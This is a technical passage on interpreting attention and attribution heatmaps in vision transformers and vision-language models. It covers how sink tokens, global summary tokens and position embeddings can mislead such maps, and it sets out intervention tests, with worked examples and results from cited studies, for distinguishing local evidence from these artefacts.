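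Removing the registers does not solve the problem in the largest model. Each layer adds its result to the class token's previous value, which an attention map does not show. In the largest DINOv2 without registers, the class token vector entering the last layer was much longer than the vector contributed by the patches, and it already closely resembled the final class token. The last attention map therefore shows a small correction to a nearly complete image representation. In the three smaller models, the class token changed sharply in the last layer.

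SigLIP 2 avoids both problems because it has no registers and its probe has no earlier value that depends on the image. Lappe and Giese similarly recommend that interpretable models leave out registers and keep the class token out of the hidden layers. But they add that such a model would also have to be prevented from storing global information in its patch tokens, for example by training neighbouring tokens to be similar. SigLIP 2 develops high-norm patch tokens, so a map of its probe's attention can be misleading about the image even when it correctly shows which tokens the probe attends to.

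### A worked example

Suppose an image contains a dog's head in patch A, its tail in patch B and plain sky in patch G. The token at G has become global and the token at A has not. The readout and the two tokens are

$$y = 0.8\, z_G + 0.2\, z_A, \qquad z_G = 0.6\, x_A + 0.3\, x_B + 0.1\, x_G, \qquad z_A = x_A$$

where $x$ is the contribution of a patch at the input and $z$ is a final token. Substituting the tokens into the readout gives

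$$y = 0.68\, x_A + 0.24\, x_B + 0.08\, x_G$$

The 0.68 for the dog's head consists of 0.2 from its own token and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 that passes through the sky token.

| Patch | Token map | Map traced to the input |
|---|---|---|
| A (head) | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| B (tail) | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| G (sky) | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Both maps add up to 1 and both are correct. The token map shows which vectors the readout used, and the traced map shows where the content of those vectors came from. Someone who mistakes the token map for a traced map would wrongly conclude that the model recognises dogs by the sky. Of the maps that Baniecki and colleagues computed for SigLIP 2, only attention relevance is an attempt at a traced map.

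In a real network, attention weights depend on the image, so covering the dog's head would change the coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 as well as $x_A$. Contributions are also vectors that can partly cancel, and the MLPs are not linear, so tracing involves approximations. *SAP-ViT* describes its own mapping from output tokens back to input patches as approximate. Tracing from the final tokens would also help little if they all converged to one direction, as they do in the simplified network of *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*.

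*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much indirect paths can matter. It studies vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, so information from an image can reach the answer through the words in between. In one picture, the relevant detail was an officer's cap. Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by its direct contribution to the answer and 51st by its strongest single path. It ranked 2nd when Yuan and colleagues added up all the paths, because many weak paths led through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

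They collect the direct contributions between tokens in a matrix $W$, scaled so that its largest entry is about 1. The matrix product $W^2$ then covers all paths with one token in between, $W^3$ those with two, and so on. Tokens can only influence later tokens, so the paths have a limited length and the sum has an exact form:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

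The parameter $\gamma$ sets the weight given to longer paths. On the MMStar benchmark, deleting the image tokens with the highest scores under this method reduced the probability of the model's response faster than doing the same with any of the seven other methods tested. But the paths start at the visual tokens, after the image encoder has mixed information between patches. If the encoder had moved information about the cap to a patch of wall, this method would trace the answer to the wall.

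### Three readings of a bright token

A token that dominates a map may provide local evidence, meaning it still describes its own patch and that patch matters. It may instead be a global summary, like the sky token in the example. Luo and colleagues found candidates for such summaries in LLaVA, whose encoder sinks decoded to the main object in the picture. Or it may be an attention sink that passes on nothing specific to the image. This seems the best description of SigLIP's outlier cells, although nobody has tested their content.

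If the map shows attention, one can look for null sinks without changing the network by multiplying each token's attention weight by its value vector. For example, if the sky token received 80% of the attention and had a value vector of length 0.02, while the token at the dog's head received the other 20% and had a value vector of length 1, the sky token would add a vector of length 0.016 and the head token one of length 0.2.

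Zhang and colleagues compared the direction of the attention output with and without the visual sinks' contribution. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received 70% of the attention on the image in Qwen3-VL-8B and 80% in the smallest Gemma 4 model tested. Removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction in Qwen3-VL-8B (cosine similarity 0.994), but in the Gemma model it left the output nearly perpendicular to the original (0.02).

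Telling whether the dominant token holds a global summary or is a sink that broadcasts a constant vector requires an intervention. The table lists the expected results for a bright token in the background or on an object.

| Test | Local evidence | Global summary | Attention sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the token's own pixels | output changes | little change | little change |
| Replace the hidden token with an average | output changes | output changes | little change if the average suits the role |
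| Swap it with the bright token of another image | output takes on the other patch's content | output moves towards the other image | little change |

In the worked example, with the coefficients held fixed and each patch contributing one unit, covering the sky lowers the output from 1 to 0.92, while deleting the sky token lowers it to 0.2. A large gap like this is typical of a global token. Covering the dog's head lowers the output to 0.32, although the head is fairly dark on the token map.

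Shifting the image and averaging maps over many images help to determine whether the network picks out the token by its position or by its content. How the network picks out the token is independent of what the token carries. Chameleon's end-of-image token, for example, has a fixed position and also holds a summary of the image.

### Replacing the hidden token

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) replaced selected visual tokens with the average visual token from ImageNet just before passing them to the language model. They asked two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternVL3.5-8B to name the objects in a photograph or draw a box around one of them.

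Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared the tokens on the object, tokens with an unusually high norm, random tokens, and the tokens with the highest attribution scores from integrated gradients. They call the high-norm tokens register tokens, although these are ordinary visual tokens rather than registers added to the model. The high-norm tokens made up about 1% of the tokens in LLaVA and 4% in InternVL. The table gives accuracy in percent.

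| Replaced tokens | LLaVA-7B, naming | LLaVA-7B, locating | InternVL, naming | InternVL, locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 35.3 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| High-norm tokens | 59.5 | 35.1 | 83.4 | 72.6 |
| Highest attribution, 1% or 4% | 52.7 | 31.5 | 77.5 | 43.6 |
| Random, 1% or 4% | 58.0 | 35.5 | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Object tokens | 19.4 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 11.3 |
| Highest attribution, 8% or 16% | 44.0 | 15.8 | 71.0 | 16.2 |
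| Random, 8% or 16% | 56.6 | 35.1 | 83.0 | 70.5 |

Replacing the high-norm tokens had no clear effect on either task. This result is more convincing than the similar one from Neo and colleagues, whose test might have been unable to detect the effect of so few tokens. In InternVL, replacing 4% of the tokens, chosen by attribution score, lowered the locating score by 29 points, while replacing the same proportion chosen by norm did not lower it.

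The result still applies only to certain images. Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept an object only if all three models recognised it in the original photograph and no longer did so after an image-editing model removed it. Like Neo and colleagues' selection, this excludes photographs in which a summary of the scene would have been enough to identify the object. Answers to questions about the weather or the type of room might depend more on the high-norm tokens.

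The brightest tokens on the attribution map mattered, but less than the object as a whole. In LLaVA-7B, replacing the object's tokens reduced naming accuracy to 19.4%, while replacing the same number of tokens with the highest attribution scores reduced it to 44.0%. Much of the evidence seems redundant, since naming accuracy was still 55.3% when the researchers replaced all of the object's tokens except the outermost ring. One bright token on a dog can therefore be real local evidence even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

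Tokens next to the object also contained information about it. Replacing one more ring of tokens around the object lowered LLaVA-7B's naming accuracy from 19.4% to 11.3%, while replacing similar numbers of random tokens had little effect. So even in a heatmap without a dominant token, a score can appear a patch or so away from the pixels that caused it.

The supplement to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* repeats the comparison on the Pascal VOC images. The object's tokens again mattered most, although for InternVL's locating score, the tokens with the highest attribution scores mattered almost as much. The repeat did not include high-norm tokens.

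The outcome of a replacement test can depend on which average is used. If replacing a bright token with an average of ordinary tokens harms the output, the token may have held information about the image, or the network may have lost a vector it depends on for every image, such as the one in DINOv2's broadcast sinks. An average over the bright tokens of many images avoids this ambiguity. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used an average over all visual tokens, but the ambiguity does not affect their result because the output did not get worse.

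Replacing a token too late in the network can also fail to show what the token did. For example, Lu and colleagues replaced CLIP's high-norm tokens in the final layers, when information from those tokens could already have passed to the class token or other patches.

### Covering the pixels

Covering a patch of the image measures how its pixels affect the output through every path in the network, without assuming which token carries their content. If a bright token lies on plain sky and covering that sky leaves the output unchanged, the token's brightness doesn't reflect evidence in that patch. Covering the object as well helps locate the evidence.

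A model's answer can stay the same even when the covered pixels were important, because vision-language models often name an object that would fit the scene. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed an object from photographs, the three models still listed it in 27% to 45% of cases. When asked whether the object was in the image, the models said yes in 56% to 70% of cases, according to the supplement to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. The probability of the answer is a more sensitive measure than the answer, because it can fall a long way before the wording changes.

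Covering part of the image can also create the kind of token under study. A grey square over a dog could cause a sink to form there, much as blacking out the background strengthened SigLIP's outlier tokens, and the sink alone might change the output. Painting in a realistic background, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

### Swapping the token between images

The best way to test whether a dominant token holds a summary that the model uses is to swap it with the dominant token from another image. The two images should have different answers but similar patches at those tokens, such as sky in both. If putting the sky token from a picture of a plane into a picture of a bird makes the model more likely to answer "plane", the patch's own content can't explain the change.

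If the bright token's position varies between images, one should swap the bright tokens of the two images, even though they are at different grid positions. Swapping by position would replace a bright token with an ordinary one, making the test closer to the replacement test.

A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret. The layer may be too early or too late, as with some of the swaps in Chameleon, so it helps to repeat the swap at several layers. The other tokens may also hold enough information about the original image to outweigh the swapped one. To test this, one can replace the object's tokens with an average during the swap and check whether the bright token now determines the answer.

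Schaumlöffel and colleagues exchanged activations between two versions of the same photograph, one with the object and one without it. This is a good design because everything else in the two images stays nearly the same. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run with the object into the run without it, at the positions of the prompt's tokens. Their measure was how much of the difference this restored:

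$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{copied}}}{P_{\text{without}} - P_{\text{with}}}$$

Here $P$ is perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the correct answer a low probability. The value is 1 if the single head restores the whole difference and 0 if it restores none of it. Over 50 images, only a few heads had large values, mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-7B and 16 to 22 of InternVL.

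This experiment shows which heads use information about the object, but not which image tokens hold that information. Copying only the dominant image token between the two versions would test that token directly. The layers are still useful for choosing a heatmap. In LLaVA, blocking attention to the object's tokens in later layers hardly affected performance, so a token that dominates only a late map is unlikely to be the source of the model's information about the object.

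### Shifting the image and averaging the maps

A bright square that marks an object should move when the object moves. A token that the network selects by position stays in the same cell. A token that forms on plain background may follow its patch or jump to another one, because several patches are often suitable.

The shift should be a whole number of patches, so that each patch keeps its content and only its position changes. For models that merge 2 × 2 patches into one visual token, it should be a multiple of two patches. Taking two overlapping crops from a larger photograph is better than filling the gap at the edge with a single colour, which would add plain patches that might become sinks. In Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, a shift also moves patches into different attention windows, which can change the map even if no token has a fixed role.

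Comparing unrelated images, such as the views from the robot's three cameras, tests the same thing less precisely. As with SigLIP 2, counting the images in which a cell ranks first is more reliable than averaging the maps. An average map can be bright in the centre just because photographers usually put the subject there.

Another way to test a dominant token in a vision-language model is to keep the image and change the question. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each question about a small object with a generic prompt, the set of sinks in the late layers stayed mostly the same, with an overlap (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either) between 0.73 and 0.92. A token that is equally bright for every question is unlikely to be evidence for one particular answer, but it could still be a summary of the image, since that wouldn't depend on the question either.

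Yuan and colleagues subtract the average contribution of all the image tokens in a picture from each token's contribution, which removes what these tokens have in common. This subtraction doesn't remove a sink that broadcasts the same vector in every image, because the sink differs from the other tokens within each image. Subtracting the average contribution of the bright tokens in many other images would remove the part that stays constant across images.

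### When removal breaks the network

Some heatmaps come from the removal of many tokens at once, and a dominant token can distort them without being bright itself. The impact maps that Wyatt and colleagues made by random pruning are of this kind. To check whether the important tokens lay on the object, they compared the share of positive impact outside the object's bounding box with the share of tokens there:

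$$m = \frac{\text{share of the positive impact outside the box}}{\text{share of the tokens outside the box}}$$

An evenly spread map gives a value of 1, and a map concentrated on the object gives a value near 0. Removing tokens at block 6 gave 0.30 for DINOv3 and 0.95 for SigLIP 2. On its own, the 0.95 would suggest that SigLIP 2 does not particularly focus on the object.

But when Wyatt and colleagues always kept SigLIP 2's five highest-norm tokens, the value fell to 0.36. Keeping five random tokens left it at 1.02. The comparison excludes the positions of the five highest-norm tokens, which have no score if they are never removed. The original map was therefore misleading, because most random selections had removed tokens that the network needed to function, and after that the object's presence made little difference. DINOv3 produced similarly poor maps, with a value of 0.82, when the researchers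 removed its class token and registers at block 3.

Removing fewer tokens does not necessarily help. At block 3, SigLIP 2's value stayed between 1.14 and 1.17 whether the researchers kept 10% or 75% of the tokens. DINOv3's value rose from 0.31 to 0.64 over the same range, because most predictions survived and no single token had much impact. Two removal maps are therefore comparable only if they were made by removing similar proportions of tokens.

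### Relevance that belongs to the position

Ordinary attribution maps assign relevance only to patches, so they cannot show when a token dominates because of its position embedding rather than the pixels of any patch. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to assign relevance to positions as well.

Once the method has traced the relevance $R(z)$ back to a token at the input, it divides it between the patch embedding $x$ and the position embedding $p$ in proportion to their values. For each entry of the vector, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the position's part is

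$$R(p) = \frac{p}{x + p}\, R(z)$$

Suppose one entry of a token has a relevance of 0.8, and the position embedding contributes 95 of the entry's total value of 100. The position then receives 0.76 and the patch 0.04. A map of the patch relevance alone would omit the 0.76, so its scores would no longer add up to the output. Assigning the full 0.8 to the patch would greatly overstate the influence of its pixels. In SigLIP's outlier cells, where the position embedding is more than ten times as long as usual, the position would probably get most of the relevance that reaches the input there.

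In principle, this kind of tracing can separate the three readings in a single backward pass. If the dominant token carries local evidence, its relevance should end at its own patch. If it carries global information, its relevance should end at other patches, and if it is a sink that depends on its position, at the position embedding. This would only work if the rules for attention and normalisation divided the relevance correctly.

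Bakish and colleagues compute each cell of their final map by adding the positive relevance of the patch to that of its position. A cell that dominates because of its position would therefore still be bright. To find such a cell, one has to plot the two relevances separately.

Bakish and colleagues tested the method on DeiT, which has learned position embeddings. Including the position improved the match between the map and the object's outline from 50.1 to 51.4 for the Base model and from 52.9 to 55.9 for the Tiny model. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, the Base model's average accuracy across different amounts of masking was 55.0% with the new map, up from 52.2%, so the new map was better at identifying pixels the model could do without. Masking the most relevant pixels first gave mixed results.

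In some examples, maps of position relevance alone covered a whole snake, bird or shark, while the ordinary maps picked out a few scattered patches. The arrangement of an object's parts can be real evidence, so high position relevance does not by itself indicate an artefact. It would be suspicious if most of the relevance fell in the same cell in image after image.

They did not test SigLIP or any vision-language model. Encoders with rotary embeddings need a different rule, because these embeddings add no vector to the token. For rotary language models, Bakish and colleagues assigned relevance to the rotation of the queries and keys in every layer instead.

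Position can also make a token useful inside the language model. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that linear classifiers could still clearly identify the four corners of the image from LLaVA's projected visual tokens, even though most other position information had disappeared. They suggest that the language model uses the corners to locate the start and end of each image row. A bright corner on a heatmap for a question about location might therefore be a reference point rather than a useless sink or evidence about the corner's content.

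### Removing a sink from the map

If the tests identify a bright token as a sink, the obvious remedy is to blank it out and rescale the rest of the map. Zhang and colleagues tried this by removing every visual token that received more than 100 times an even share of attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised how often the brightest remaining token was on the object in question from 0% to 20%, averaged over the upper half of the layers. Editing the sinks' keys raised it to 45%, probably in part because the edit also affected sinks below the threshold.

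In models without strong sinks, blanking out the brightest tokens made the maps worse. In InternVL3-8B, where 85% of the tokens above the threshold were on the object, the share fell from 62% to 50%. Extreme brightness alone is therefore not a good reason to discard a token.

The choice of layer and head can matter more than the cleaning. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest visual token was on the object in 80% of images at the best layer and in none at the layer where the sinks were strongest. Heads that gave most of their image attention to sinks gave the object about a tenth of what it would get if attention were spread evenly, while other heads gave it 10 to 30 times the even share. Averaging all heads can hide the ones that attend to the object.

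Zhang and colleagues also used the maps to choose a part of the image to enlarge and show the model again. When Qwen3-VL-8B was given this second view, the enlarged part missed the object in 78% of cases with the original map and in 10% after they edited the keys. The edit had a much smaller effect on the answers. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points with the original map and by 3.7 points with the edited one.
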